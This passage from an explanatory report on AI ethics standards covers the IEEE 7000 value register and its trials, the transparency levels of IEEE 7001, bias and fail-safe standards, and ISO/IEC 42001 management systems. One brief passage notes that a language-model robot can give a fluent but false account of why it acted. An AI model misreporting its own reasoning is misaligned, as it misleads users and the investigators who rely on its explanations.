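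Informed consent, for example, is a quality of privacy. For the telemedicine platform, Spiekermann and Winkler break it down into four requirements. The platform should give patients a meaningful description of how it uses their data, make sure their consent is truly voluntary, let them decline easily, and keep them from consenting to something they do not understand.

In the fourth process, the team asks what could stop the system from meeting each requirement. Every realistic threat needs a control, meaning a measure that prevents or reduces it. Some controls, such as hiring more shop staff, are organisational and need no new technology. For critical values such as health, the team also analyses how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and records the risk that remains.

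The results go into a value register, which numbers every step so readers can trace a feature back to the value behind it. Suppose a customer says of the retailer's app, "I don't mind the shop knowing where I am, but I want to know who else can see it." The wording of the requirement in this example follows Spiekermann and Winkler's 2022 article, and the remark, numbers and other details are invented. The entry could look like this.

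| Part of the register | Entry |
|---|---|
| Core value 2 | Privacy |
| Value quality 2.1 | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement 2.1.1 | Customers can consent to location tracking in an easy and informed way, with information that they can reach instantly and understand without legal knowledge |
| Threshold | After one minute with the notice, at least 18 of 20 customers over 65 can say who receives their location and how to turn tracking off |
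| Threat | The notice is a long legal text that customers accept without reading |
| Control | A notice of at most 60 words in large type, with "Agree" and "Decline" buttons of equal size |
| Approved by | Head of customer service, after review by six customer representatives |

The threshold makes the requirement testable. If only 12 of the 20 customers answer correctly, the notice fails and the team has to rewrite it. But the test covers only understanding, so the retailer would need another test for whether consent is voluntary, such as checking that customers who decline can still call for help at a fixed point in the shop.

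The retailer also chooses the threshold, and it could have settled for 10 out of 20. A clear test would still leave open whether an auditor could object to that threshold.

Transparency management keeps the register up to date and makes the decisions available to others. In the 2020 article, the register also records which stakeholders took part, where they disagreed and who signed off the result. After launch, the organisation can use it to check whether the values appeared as planned. If customers start to feel watched, the team can add that to the register and review the requirements and risks again.

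### A test with students

*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) tested whether the three questions help people think of more values than product roadmapping does. Product roadmapping is a common planning method in which a company decides what features to add based on technology, competitors and customer needs.

The participants were 71 master's students in information systems. Twelve worked on an app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear and 35, in 18 teams, on the telemedicine platform. After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, they made a roadmap. Several weeks later, after six hours on the ethical theories, they answered the three questions about the same product. The researchers counted an idea only the first time a student or team mentioned it, so ideas already in the roadmap did not count again in the ethical task.

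| Average per student or team | Roadmap | Ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible adverse effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholder groups | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Classes of value covered (such as social or technical) | 2.1 | 4.3 |

On average, the ethical questions produced more than three times as many ideas about values. The ratio ranged from about 2.4 for telemedicine to about five for the courier app. The utilitarian question again produced the most ideas, with 9.3 per student or team, compared with 5.9 for virtue ethics and 2.5 for duty ethics. But 44 of the 47 virtues students identified came up in the virtue ethics task, which supports using more than one theory.

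The comparison favours the ethical questions in at least two ways. One of them asked directly about harms, whereas the roadmap task asked about technology, competition and user needs, so it is not very surprising that students listed harms only when asked for them. Students also did the ethical task second, when they already knew the product. Not counting repeated ideas reduces this advantage but does not remove it. A better test of the theories would give a separate group the same amount of time and simply ask it to list benefits and harms, or give it the hazard table from BS 8611.

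The study also measured only ideas: the students suggested product features, but nobody built them or checked whether they would protect anyone. More ideas are useful only if some of them are important and are kept after the ranking. The study covered only the search for values, which is part of one of the five processes. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that using students is a potential weakness and that experienced managers might respond differently.

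They also found that only 1.1% of the value ideas from the ethical task were environmental, although the smart bear would create electronic waste and its AI would use energy. The standard's ranking criteria include preserving the environment, but a team that relies on the three questions may have no environmental value to rank. The team can avoid this by naming nature as a stakeholder or adding a question about it.

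### What organisations have done with it

Most public accounts of IEEE 7000 in use end before the product is finished. The telemedicine case is the most detailed, but it was an analysis of a business plan. Its stakeholder representatives may have been mostly students, since Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) mention innovation management students who identified values for a Viennese telemedicine start-up. The case shows that the method can change what people discuss, but it provides no evidence about patient outcomes.

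The Austrian IT consultancy msg Plaut has used the standard in a project with a large private education provider to develop business management software with an AI assistant. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, Svenja Schröder, the consultancy's head of requirements engineering, reports that workshops for the client helped to find risks early and to build trust with the client's works council, which represents its employees. These benefits are plausible, but they are the consultancy's own impressions, and the software was still in development.

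UNICEF's Yoma platform is the closest to a working product. Its chief technology officer told Spiekermann that the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and that he would use it again. This is one person's estimate of change in the design process, given to the method's main author, and it does not show which features changed.

WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* says that an associated UNICEF project for young people in Africa won an award in 2023. It also says that BMW "successfully tested" the standard, but does not name a product or explain what counted as success. A buyer can learn little about a particular car or app from either statement.

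The defence case is hypothetical. Hofstetter and Verbovszky interviewed ten German officers, a sample they call non-representative, about the armed forces' moral code and AI. They then worked through the crewless tank as an example. One value quality they list under human dignity is that a human must authorise fire. They suggest that the AI could show the probability that a target is legitimate and a countdown of how long firing would still be useful, then wait for a person to press a button.

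They conclude that requirements like these make the ethics of an AI measurable, but that goes too far. A test can show that the countdown is accurate, but not that a soldier with eight seconds left decides freely. The countdown could even add to the pressure to fire. The standard's use in defence was also contested from the start. Hofstetter and Verbovszky report a very close vote among members of the standards body on whether it applied to defence systems.

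*The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) also applied the method to generative AI. It looked for values that a career-counselling chatbot undermined in its conversations, and traced these problems to characteristics of the system. This suggests that the method can be useful for diagnosing a chatbot's behaviour even when the team that built it did not follow the standard from the beginning.

### Who decides which values come first

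The most serious objection to IEEE 7000 is probably that a company ranks the values for its own product and has an interest in the result. It could collect hundreds of concerns, put the convenient ones at the top and still have a well-kept register.

The telemedicine case shows how much the ranking of values affects the product. Spiekermann and Winkler advised the chief executive to put knowledge first and build a platform where doctors help each other with difficult diagnoses, which would have meant sharing patient data between doctors under strong security. The chief executive put equality first and chose a simple help desk that would refer any patient, insured or not, to a good specialist and would store much less data. Both choices are defensible, and the decision was the chief executive's.

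Spiekermann and Winkler reply that companies are not free to rank values however they like. Laws and human rights agreements limit the ranking, and companies also have to consider ethical guidelines. The retailer's customers might care more about helpfulness than privacy, but a check against data protection law would still move privacy far enough up the ranking for the app to comply.

This works for privacy in Europe, where the law is detailed and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. It works less well for values that the law hardly protects, such as people's patience with their doctors. Guidelines do not make up for this weak legal protection, because the organisation only has to consider them under the standard. Hofstetter and Verbovszky also say that the maker's justified economic interests must count in the ranking.

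Spiekermann and Winkler's second reply draws on Max Scheler, an early twentieth-century German philosopher. He held that values exist independently of what anyone thinks and have a natural order, in which higher values last longer and are worth having for their own sake. Respect between doctors would therefore rank above the efficiency of a database, whatever the chief executive prefers. But many people reject Scheler's theory, and those who accept it can still disagree about where a value ranks. In a real dispute, the company would probably rely on the Value Lead's judgement.

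As another check, the 2020 article recommends that executives get the true consent of stakeholder representatives before settling the ranking. This could be a strong safeguard if the representatives include critics of the product, as the article also recommends, but a much weaker one if the company picks people who are likely to agree.

So the replies deal fairly well with unlawful rankings but not with lawful, self-serving ones. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), which compares several frameworks, similarly finds that voluntary ones such as the IEEE 7000 series may do less about systemic risks than binding law, because nobody can enforce them. IEEE 7000 at least leaves a record of who chose the priorities, so an outsider who gets to see the register can criticise the choice and name the person who made it.

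### What a conformity claim covers

Clause 4 sets the conditions for claiming conformity, and the claim covers how a team designed a particular system. Each of the five process clauses lists outcomes, tasks and outputs, and Hofstetter and Verbovszky describe the standard as requiring both a specific process and specific work products. A company that claims conformity for its booking app should therefore be able to produce the app's concept of operations, ranked values and register. Hofstetter and Verbovszky also say that only a single system can be certified under the standard, not the company that makes it. IEEE (2021) offers the standard as a free PDF, so a buyer can check a supplier's claim against its exact wording.

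Some accounts of the standard overstate its requirements. Spiekermann and Winkler write that an organisation "must" also meet five conditions, such as an open project culture and enough time for ethical work. Those conditions are in the introduction, which ISO/IEC/IEEE state is not part of the standard. The introduction says only that the standard is easier to apply where such policies exist. An organisation could therefore conform without them, though its ethical work would probably be worse.

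Hofstetter and Verbovszky write that the process and its work products demonstrate full conformity with applicable law. IEEE's disclaimer about regulations contradicts this.

Certificates for individuals can also cause confusion. According to WU Vienna, Austria's national standards body certified 43 professionals as "VBE Ambassadors" in the programme's first nine months. The certificate covers a person's knowledge of the method, so employing a certified person does not show that any of a company's products conforms to IEEE 7000.

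Conformity also does not mean that a system reaches a particular level of fairness or privacy. According to its scope, *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022* (iTeh Standards, 2022) gives no specific guidance on how to design algorithms for such values. A team that puts fairness first still needs a more specific document, such as IEEE 7003 on algorithmic bias, to decide what to measure and how much bias is acceptable.

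## Setting targets for transparency, bias and fail-safe design

Some standards in the IEEE 7000 series cover a single property of a system, such as transparency or the ability to fail safely. A team can use one of these standards to make a value it has ranked under IEEE 7000 more specific, or apply the standard without using IEEE 7000. IEEE 7001, on transparency, comes closest to setting a measurable target because it defines numbered levels that a system either meets or doesn't.

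### What counts as transparency

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of the standard shortly before IEEE published it. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information from an autonomous system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and the stakeholder must be able to understand it. Because the information can come from the designers, even a printed manual counts.

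This standard defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself in response to some input, with varying degrees of human involvement. The definition covers chatbots and medical diagnosis software as well as care robots and self-driving vehicles. The published scope includes systems that could cause any of the harms IEEE lists, including physical, psychological, economic and reputational harm.

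People need different information from the same system, so the standard sets separate levels for five groups of stakeholders:

- users
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certification agencies
- incident and accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses

An elderly woman with a care robot may want to know what it would do if she fell. If she does fall and the robot fails to call for help, an investigator needs to know what its sensors detected and why it didn't call.

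### The levels

Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each level from 1 upwards is a requirement, and the assessor decides whether the system demonstrably meets it. The table shows the levels for two of the groups. The wording for users follows *Mind The Gap* by Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), who used a late draft of the standard and found no significant differences for their purposes between it and the published version. The wording for investigators follows the shortened version for robots in the 2021 article, so the published text may differ in detail.

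| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | None |
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, including scenarios | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A function that briefly explains what the system has just done | The log also records high-level decisions and follows an existing open or industry standard |
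| 4 | A function that briefly explains what the system does in a given situation | The log also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Investigators also get tools to help them visualise the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer may offer interactive training instead of a manual. An assessor therefore has to list every level a system reaches for users, not just the highest.

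For the public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine, and higher levels require warnings and information about the data it collects. The levels for certification agencies start with documents showing how the manufacturer tested the system, and higher levels may require the source code and everything else needed to repeat the tests. The levels for lawyers mostly concern the company. They start with certified quality management and go on to an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and complete audit trails.

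The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time already had or could easily add. They deliberately made the higher levels harder, and some depended on techniques that researchers were still developing. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* shows why those levels matter with the example of driverless cars, whose data recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. To find out why, investigators would need a level 4 log.

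Levels 3 to 5 for users are hard to check. An assessor can easily confirm that a robot answers the question "why did you just do that?", but it is harder to confirm that the answer is true. A robot that runs on a language model can give a fluent reason that has little to do with the real cause of its behaviour. A false explanation doesn't count as transparency under the standard's definition, so checking that the function exists is not enough.

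### Scoring a toy and specifying a cleaning robot

Assessors use IEEE 7001 to score an existing system, in a System Transparency Assessment, and designers use it to set target levels for a system that does not exist yet, in a System Transparency Specification. Winfield and colleagues give a fictional example of each. They score RoboTED, the robot teddy bear from the BS 8611 example, assuming that its makers have added the recommended data logger. They then set targets for a robot vacuum cleaner that a company called nextVac wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes.

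| Group | RoboTED: level reached and evidence | nextVac: target and what it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents that covers risks such as addiction and over-trust, and an interactive online guide | 1 and 2: a full manual for use and maintenance, and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1: the bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes up | 2: lights and sounds show what the robot is doing, physical cues show where its sensors are, and public information explains what data it stores |
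| Certification agencies | 2: a certificate for electric toy safety, and descriptions of the system and its validation | 3: a safety certificate, the same kind of descriptions, and a simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | 2: a data logger | 3: a data logger that also records high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2: an ethical risk assessment | 4: certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and audit trails |

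A strict assessor could question several of these entries. In the 2021 draft, level 1 for users requires a manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances, but the evidence for RoboTED is mostly about how parents should use the bear and avoid its risks. The lawyers' entry cites only the ethical risk assessment. Levels for most groups are cumulative, so the assessor should probably also ask for evidence of quality management, which is level 1 in the nextVac example.

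nextVac's target for investigators has a similar gap. Level 3 requires a log that follows an existing standard, but Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that no such standard existed for robots in general. Their entry for nextVac mentions only the other half of the requirement, that the log records high-level decisions. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an ethical black box* (2022) later announced a draft format for logs from social robots, which could help to fill this gap. But a company that promised level 3 in 2021 could not have fully delivered it.

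A careful reader can still learn from these entries' scores. For example, RoboTED has cameras for eyes but reaches only level 1 for the public. A friend who visits the child will hear that the bear is a robot, but level 1 does not guarantee that anyone will tell her or her parents what it records.

### Choosing a level

A system complies with the draft of IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot whose only transparency measure is a good manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues say that merely stating compliance would therefore be misleading, and that a company should give the level for each group. A buyer who reads "complies with IEEE 7001" in a brochure would need to ask for the full assessment to learn those levels.

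The standard also leaves the choice of target to the designer. The 2021 article recommends basing it on an ethical risk assessment, such as one using BS 8611, and says safety-critical systems will probably need higher levels. nextVac first visits healthcare facilities and talks to staff and cleaning contractors. It then drafts the transparency targets, writes a first product specification, assesses its ethical risks, and repeats the process until the specification addresses both the targets and the risks.

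nextVac also explains why it does not aim higher. Its robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate, so it does not need to answer questions from users. It does not learn, so investigators do not need its reasons for each decision. These explanations are perhaps the most useful part of the specification, because someone can challenge them. If a later version does learn, for example, the argument against level 4 for investigators no longer holds.

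A higher level of transparency is not always better. A talking bear that explains its behaviour could reveal personal information about the child who owns it. Data loggers can conflict with privacy too, as with RoboTED, although nextVac promises that its log will hold no personal data. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which tools for explaining a model made people overconfident in it. Explanations could therefore worsen the over-trust that worried RoboTED's assessors.

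### Whether designers find the levels usable

Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021. Each interviewee saw one of the first three levels for users and one of two scenarios from the standard's appendices. The scenarios were about a video site that moderates content and a lender that scores loan applicants.

Only four interviewees found the level appropriate for the scenario, while eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions and seven did not. More than half thought the levels gave too little information to put them into practice. A software engineer with 30 years' experience complained that level 1 did not specify who the users were or what they needed to know. He said "can't answer that question" about whether he had provided accessible information.

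This is a serious problem for a standard meant to set measurable and testable levels. A yes-or-no test is unclear if its terms are vague, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether a 40-page manual is "accessible". They could make the test clearer by adding their own threshold, such as the number of users who must understand the manual, as a team would under IEEE 7000.

The study probably overstates the problem somewhat. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and the participants judged a short description of a level, not a full specification. The researchers recruited them partly through their own networks, and most worked in France. Eighteen of the 22 did not use standards for the parts of a system that users see, so some may have expected a design manual. The researchers say that standards aren't necessarily meant to provide detailed design guidance.

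*Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment in which a service robot gave people more and better information, supported by gestures and by signs in the room. The researchers based these measures on the parts of IEEE 7001 that cover users, the public and bystanders. The experiment shows that a team can turn the standard's text into features, but not that another team would choose the same ones.

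### Bias

IEEE 7003, which IEEE approved in 2024 and published in January 2025, gives developers processes for dealing with bias in algorithms. IEEE (2024) lists three main elements:

- criteria for choosing the data sets used to check a system for bias
- guidelines for setting and communicating the limits within which the developer has validated the system
- suggestions for managing users' expectations, so that they do not misread its outputs

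The central document is a "bias profile", in which the developer records how it has considered bias across the system's life cycle. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), which sells help with the standard, also mentions identifying stakeholders and testing data quality.

Suppose a bank builds a system to recommend loans and tests it on customers aged 25 to 65. The bank should tell users that it has not validated the system for students or pensioners. If the system gives lower scores to people from one district, the bank should also warn loan officers that living there does not itself cause people to miss payments.

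The standard does not treat all bias as bad. IEEE's working group distinguishes harmful bias, which contributes to systemic inequality, from productive bias, which helps a system make its predictions. For example, a heart disease model that gives more weight to age has a productive bias. But the developer decides which biases are productive, so an insurer could classify a pattern as productive because it is profitable, even if the customers who pay more because of it consider it unfair.

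The published scope does not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable, so the developer almost certainly has to set that threshold too. The bank could record that its system approves 60% of men and 50% of women with similar incomes, explain why it accepts the gap, and still have a thorough bias profile. The profile would at least show a regulator or a customer's lawyer the gap and the bank's reason for accepting it.

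IEEE originally planned to provide methods to help users "certify how they worked" to eliminate negative bias, including bias against groups that the law does not explicitly protect. The published scope covers only helping users to "address" bias. This goal is more realistic, since a developer can rarely remove every unwanted pattern from a large data set, but it also makes a claim of conformity weaker evidence about how biased the resulting system is.

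### Fail-safe design

A fail-safe mechanism is meant to put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong. The safe state depends on where the system is. A hospital delivery robot can usually stop, unless it is blocking a fire exit, but a drone that stops its motors in the air will fall on anyone below.

IEEE 7009, published in July 2024, covers the design of fail-safe mechanisms. Wallace, who chairs the working group, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. IEEE (2024) describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using them, which both developers and regulators can use.

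According to an early project description, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* would provide a way to measure, test and certify how safely a system fails "on a scale from weak to strong". This scale would have been similar to the levels in IEEE 7001, but the scope that IEEE (2024) published no longer mentions it. The standard's index terms include "acceptable risk" and "residual risk", which suggests that the organisation responsible for a system has to decide how much risk may remain. Two conforming products could therefore differ greatly in how often they fail dangerously.

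The group did more than most to connect its work to research. Wallace published a list of 505 sources the group had gathered for the standard and a planned extension. Most are systematic reviews, and 70 are individual empirical studies. But Wallace warns that the listed sources did not necessarily influence the text. The list also does not show whether products designed under IEEE 7009 fail more safely, which nobody could have known before the standard existed.

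The extension, P7009.1, covers how people should intervene when a system already in use behaves abnormally. IEEE authorised the project in November 2024, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists it as forthcoming.

### Emulated empathy and the other standards

IEEE 7014, another 2024 standard, covers systems that detect, respond to or simulate human emotions. It would apply to a companion chatbot that says it has missed its user, and arguably to RoboTED. It sets out ethical considerations and practices for designers but leaves them to judge how much simulated affection is too much for a particular user. That judgement is especially hard when the user is a child or a lonely adult, who may benefit from the affection and also come to depend on it.

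Four other standards in the series do not set levels either:

- IEEE 7002 sets requirements for an engineering process that protects the personal data of employees, customers and other users, according to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020).
- IEEE 7005 deals with how employers handle data about their staff, and how open they are about it.
- IEEE 7007 provides ontologies, which are formal descriptions of concepts and the relations between them, for people who design ethical robots. It helps engineers to use the same terms but gives them no target.
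- IEEE 7010 helps organisations to measure how a system affects human well-being, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes. It recommends measuring these effects but does not say how much well-being is enough.

IEEE lists 7003 and 7009 as active, and the 2021 edition of IEEE 7001, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, is still current. The first ten-year review in the series, for IEEE 7010, is due by 2030.

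### The CertifAIEd programme

IEEE SA also runs CertifAIEd, a training and certification programme that covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. It came out of an earlier IEEE SA project to write criteria for certifying AI systems and create marks that consumers could recognise.

CertifAIEd has its own criteria. IEEE (2022) credits its transparency specification to a group of volunteers from fields such as law, computer science and auditing. The group's chair, Eleanor Watson, also co-wrote the 2021 article on IEEE 7001, so the two documents probably share some ideas. But IEEE SA says only that IEEE 7001 "complements" the programme. A CertifAIEd mark for transparency is therefore not a score under IEEE 7001, and a buyer cannot tell from it whether a robot keeps a log that accident investigators could use.

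IEEE SA's introduction to the programme also gives no passing score. A company that shows a buyer the certification mark should be able to supply the criteria the assessor used, the evidence for each one, and the version of the system assessed. The version is especially important for AI products, because a company may replace the underlying model several times a year.

### Checking a property or checking a process

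Levels make some claims much easier to check. If nextVac says its robot reaches level 2 for investigators, a hospital can run the robot into a chair and look for the collision in the log. To check a claim that nextVac followed IEEE 7000, the hospital can read the value register, but must then judge whether the company listened to the right people and ranked their values fairly.

However, each of these standards covers few hazards. IEEE 7001 deals directly with only one of RoboTED's 13 hazards, the lack of transparency. It may also slightly reduce deception and over-trust through the manual and the bear's announcement that it is a robot. But the bear could get the same transparency score with or without the child-minding function that its assessors wanted to remove.

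A company could also choose the property on which its product does best. A maker of companion robots might advertise a high level of transparency and not mention that it never assessed whether users become dependent on the robots. A process such as IEEE 7000 makes this harder, because the company has to ask stakeholders what worries them before it decides what to measure. The two approaches work best when the team first finds out which properties matter and then uses standards with levels or tests where these exist.

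Buyers and regulators can also set the level instead of leaving it to the manufacturer. A hospital could require level 3 for investigators in its contract, and nextVac would have to meet it regardless of its own risk assessment. The hospital would then need to understand its patients and wards well enough to choose a suitable level, and know enough about robots to judge whether anyone can supply it.

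## Building an AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation governs all the AI it chooses to include in its management system, whereas a hospital can use IEEE 7001 to set a transparency level for one robot. Its requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10, which have the same numbers, titles and core text as those of ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that already follows one of those standards will recognise most of the steps.

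A hypothetical recruitment agency has 150 staff and three AI systems: a CV-screening model bought from a supplier, a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, and a tool that drafts job advertisements. A large client wants the agency to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

### Scope and leadership

Under Clause 4, the agency lists the internal and external issues that affect its AI, such as discrimination law and its contracts with clients. It also has to decide whether climate change is relevant. It then works out its role for each system, because the role can affect which controls apply. For the CV model, the agency is the supplier's customer, but it also provides its own clients with a service based on the model.

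Next, the agency identifies the interested parties, including applicants, and what they require. It then decides which of those requirements the management system will address. Applicants may well want a person to read every CV. The agency has to consider whether this requirement is relevant, but the standard doesn't oblige it to agree.

The agency then sets out the scope of the management system in writing. The rest of the standard applies only within that scope.

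Clause 5 makes top management responsible for the AI policy and for providing enough resources. Top management must also assign responsibility for making sure the management system conforms to the standard and for reporting on how well it works. The policy must commit the agency to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. If the scope covers only one department, "top management" means the people who run that department, so the agency's directors might not be involved at all.

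### Assessing risks and impacts

Clause 6 contains most of the difficult work. The agency first sets risk criteria to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies risks and assesses their possible consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, as well as how likely each risk is, where applicable. It compares the level of each risk with the criteria and decides which risks to deal with first.

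The process must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when the agency repeats it. BS 8611 does not require this consistency. An auditor could reasonably ask the agency what "medium" means and whether two of its managers would give the same rating.

The two documents also use "risk" differently. In BS 8611, a risk is always a risk of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and the agency looks for risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives. If its main objective is to fill vacancies faster, it could list many risks and hardly mention applicants.

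The AI system impact assessment makes this less likely. The agency determines how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. It must consider the technical and social context and the law in each place where it uses the system. For example, the CV model might reject people who took time off to care for a relative, or a recruiter might misuse its scores to decide starting salaries. The agency must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment.

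Clause 6.1.4 does not limit the impact assessment to systems that could have a high impact, although *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes it that way. The guidance in Annex B lets an organisation define when an assessment is needed, so the agency could perhaps justify skipping one for the advertisement tool. It would need a written reason, and an assumption that the tool was harmless would be a weak one, since the wording of an advertisement can affect who applies.

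### Choosing controls

The agency decides which controls it needs to address its risks, then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any. Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups.

| Group | Number of controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Policies (A.2) | 3 | Document an AI policy; check how it affects other policies; review it at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation (A.3) | 2 | Define roles and responsibilities; set up a process for reporting concerns |
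| Resources (A.4) | 5 | Document the data used; document the tools used; document the staff involved and their skills |
| Assessing impacts (A.5) | 4 | Set up an assessment process; assess impacts on individuals and groups; assess impacts on society |
| System life cycle (A.6) | 9 | Set objectives for responsible development; define tests and when to use them; keep event logs while the system is in use |
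| Data (A.7) | 5 | Record where data came from; set requirements for its quality; document how the organisation prepares it |
| Information for interested parties (A.8) | 4 | Give users the information they need; let outsiders report harm; plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems (A.9) | 3 | Define processes for responsible use; set objectives for it; keep to the intended use |
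| Third parties and customers (A.10) | 3 | Divide responsibilities with partners and suppliers; check that suppliers fit the organisation's approach; consider customers' needs |

Most of these controls involve defining, documenting or assessing something. The control on testing, for instance, requires an organisation that adopts it to define its tests and the criteria for using them, but sets no pass mark.

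Annex B gives guidance on every control, and some of it is quite demanding. A process for reporting concerns should allow confidential or anonymous reports, protect people from reprisals, and have qualified staff with the power to investigate. The agency has to consider this guidance but doesn't have to justify departing from it in its Statement of Applicability. It could adopt the control and offer only a shared mailbox that the head of recruitment reads, even though few employees would use it to report concerns about that manager.

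### Writing the Statement of Applicability

The Statement of Applicability lists the controls the agency considers necessary. In it, the agency must justify each control it includes and each Annex A control it leaves out. ISO/IEC 42001 gives two examples of valid grounds for leaving out a control: the risk assessment shows no need for it, or external requirements such as laws do not call for it or make an exception. Other grounds are possible, so if the agency cited cost, an auditor would have to judge that reason on its merits.

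Three entries in the agency's statement could look like this.

| Control | Included? | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Document the system's design and development (A.6.2.3) | No | The agency develops no AI. It gets design documents from its suppliers under A.10.3 |
| Keep event logs (A.6.2.8) | Yes | Without logs, staff cannot investigate a rejected applicant's complaint |
| A recruiter rereads one in ten rejected CVs (the agency's own control) | Yes | The impact assessment found that the model may reject people with career breaks |

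An organization that leaves out a control must still meet the requirements in the clauses. If the agency dropped all four controls on impact assessment from its statement of applicability, Clauses 6 and 8 would still require it to assess impacts.

The agency also writes a plan for treating the risks. Its designated managers must approve the plan and accept the risks that remain. The standard does not require the agency to ask the applicants, who bear much of the remaining risk, whether they accept it.

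### Running the system, checking it and correcting it

Clause 7, on support, requires the agency to provide resources, keep evidence that staff are competent and make sure they know the AI policy. Clause 8 requires it to implement its controls and monitor whether they work. The agency must also repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals "or" when someone proposes a significant change. Read literally, the "or" would let the agency wait for its annual assessment even if the supplier replaced the whole model in the meantime. Most auditors would probably expect assessments both at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed.

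Clause 9 requires internal audits, which check whether the management system conforms to the standard and to the agency's own rules. Top management then reviews the audit results, past nonconformities and any changes in what interested parties expect, and decides what to improve.

Suppose an internal audit finds that the supplier updated the CV model in March and nobody repeated the bias test. Clause 10 requires the agency to deal with the immediate problem, so it runs the test. The agency also has to look for the cause, and finds that the contract doesn't require the supplier to announce updates. It renegotiates the contract, checks whether the chatbot's supplier also makes unannounced updates, and later reviews whether the change worked. This corrective process is probably the most useful part of a management system, because if the agency had only repeated the test, it would have had the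 same problem after the next update.

The certification body carries out its own audit, under rules in ISO/IEC 42006.

### Four supporting documents

KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026), a guide from a company that sells certification, describes the supporting standards as not mandatory for certification. This is true of the four most relevant ones except ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms and explains basic concepts such as neural networks and reinforcement learning. ISO/IEC 42001 cites it as a normative reference, so at least some of its content counts as requirements. For the agency, this mostly means using the defined terms as its auditor does.

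ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks and builds on ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, it helps organisations identify risks by looking at their AI-related objectives and possible sources of risk. If fairness is an objective, the agency could ask how poor training data, a possible source of risk, might undermine it.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) leaves the organisation's overall risk appetite to its governing body, such as its board. It notes that stakeholders can help define fairness criteria and identify what counts as bias. Following this advice would give the agency's applicants some influence over the criteria, but the agency can ignore it and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001.

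ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), includes a template and a taxonomy of harms and benefits, which could save a small organisation a lot of work. The final draft defines a "sensitive use" as a use that can have a significant adverse impact on people or society. It also recommends reassessing a system before changing its users, its data or where it operates, which would help with unannounced updates. An organisation that assesses only "high-risk" systems should document its own definition of the term.

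ISO/IEC TR 24368, the supporting document that deals most directly with ethics, gives an overview of ethical and societal concerns about AI. Because it is a Technical Report, it sets no requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 mentions it only in a note to the guidance on societal impacts and in the bibliography.

### How the standard treats ethical harm

The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 covers much of what BS 8611 calls "ethical harm", although ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent term. Under the guidance in Annex B, an organisation should consider whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, their physical or psychological well-being, human rights, or society. It should also consider the needs of groups such as children, elderly people and workers. Possible societal impacts include environmental damage, misinformation and loss of access to loans or healthcare.

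The standard does not prohibit any of these harms or set a maximum level of risk. Dhiman notes that it leaves context, contracts or law to define what counts as an unacceptable or high risk. The EU AI Act, for example, bans certain uses of AI. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 has to commit to meeting the requirements that apply to it, so such a ban limits the risks it can accept. The organisation sets its own limit for harms that are legal.

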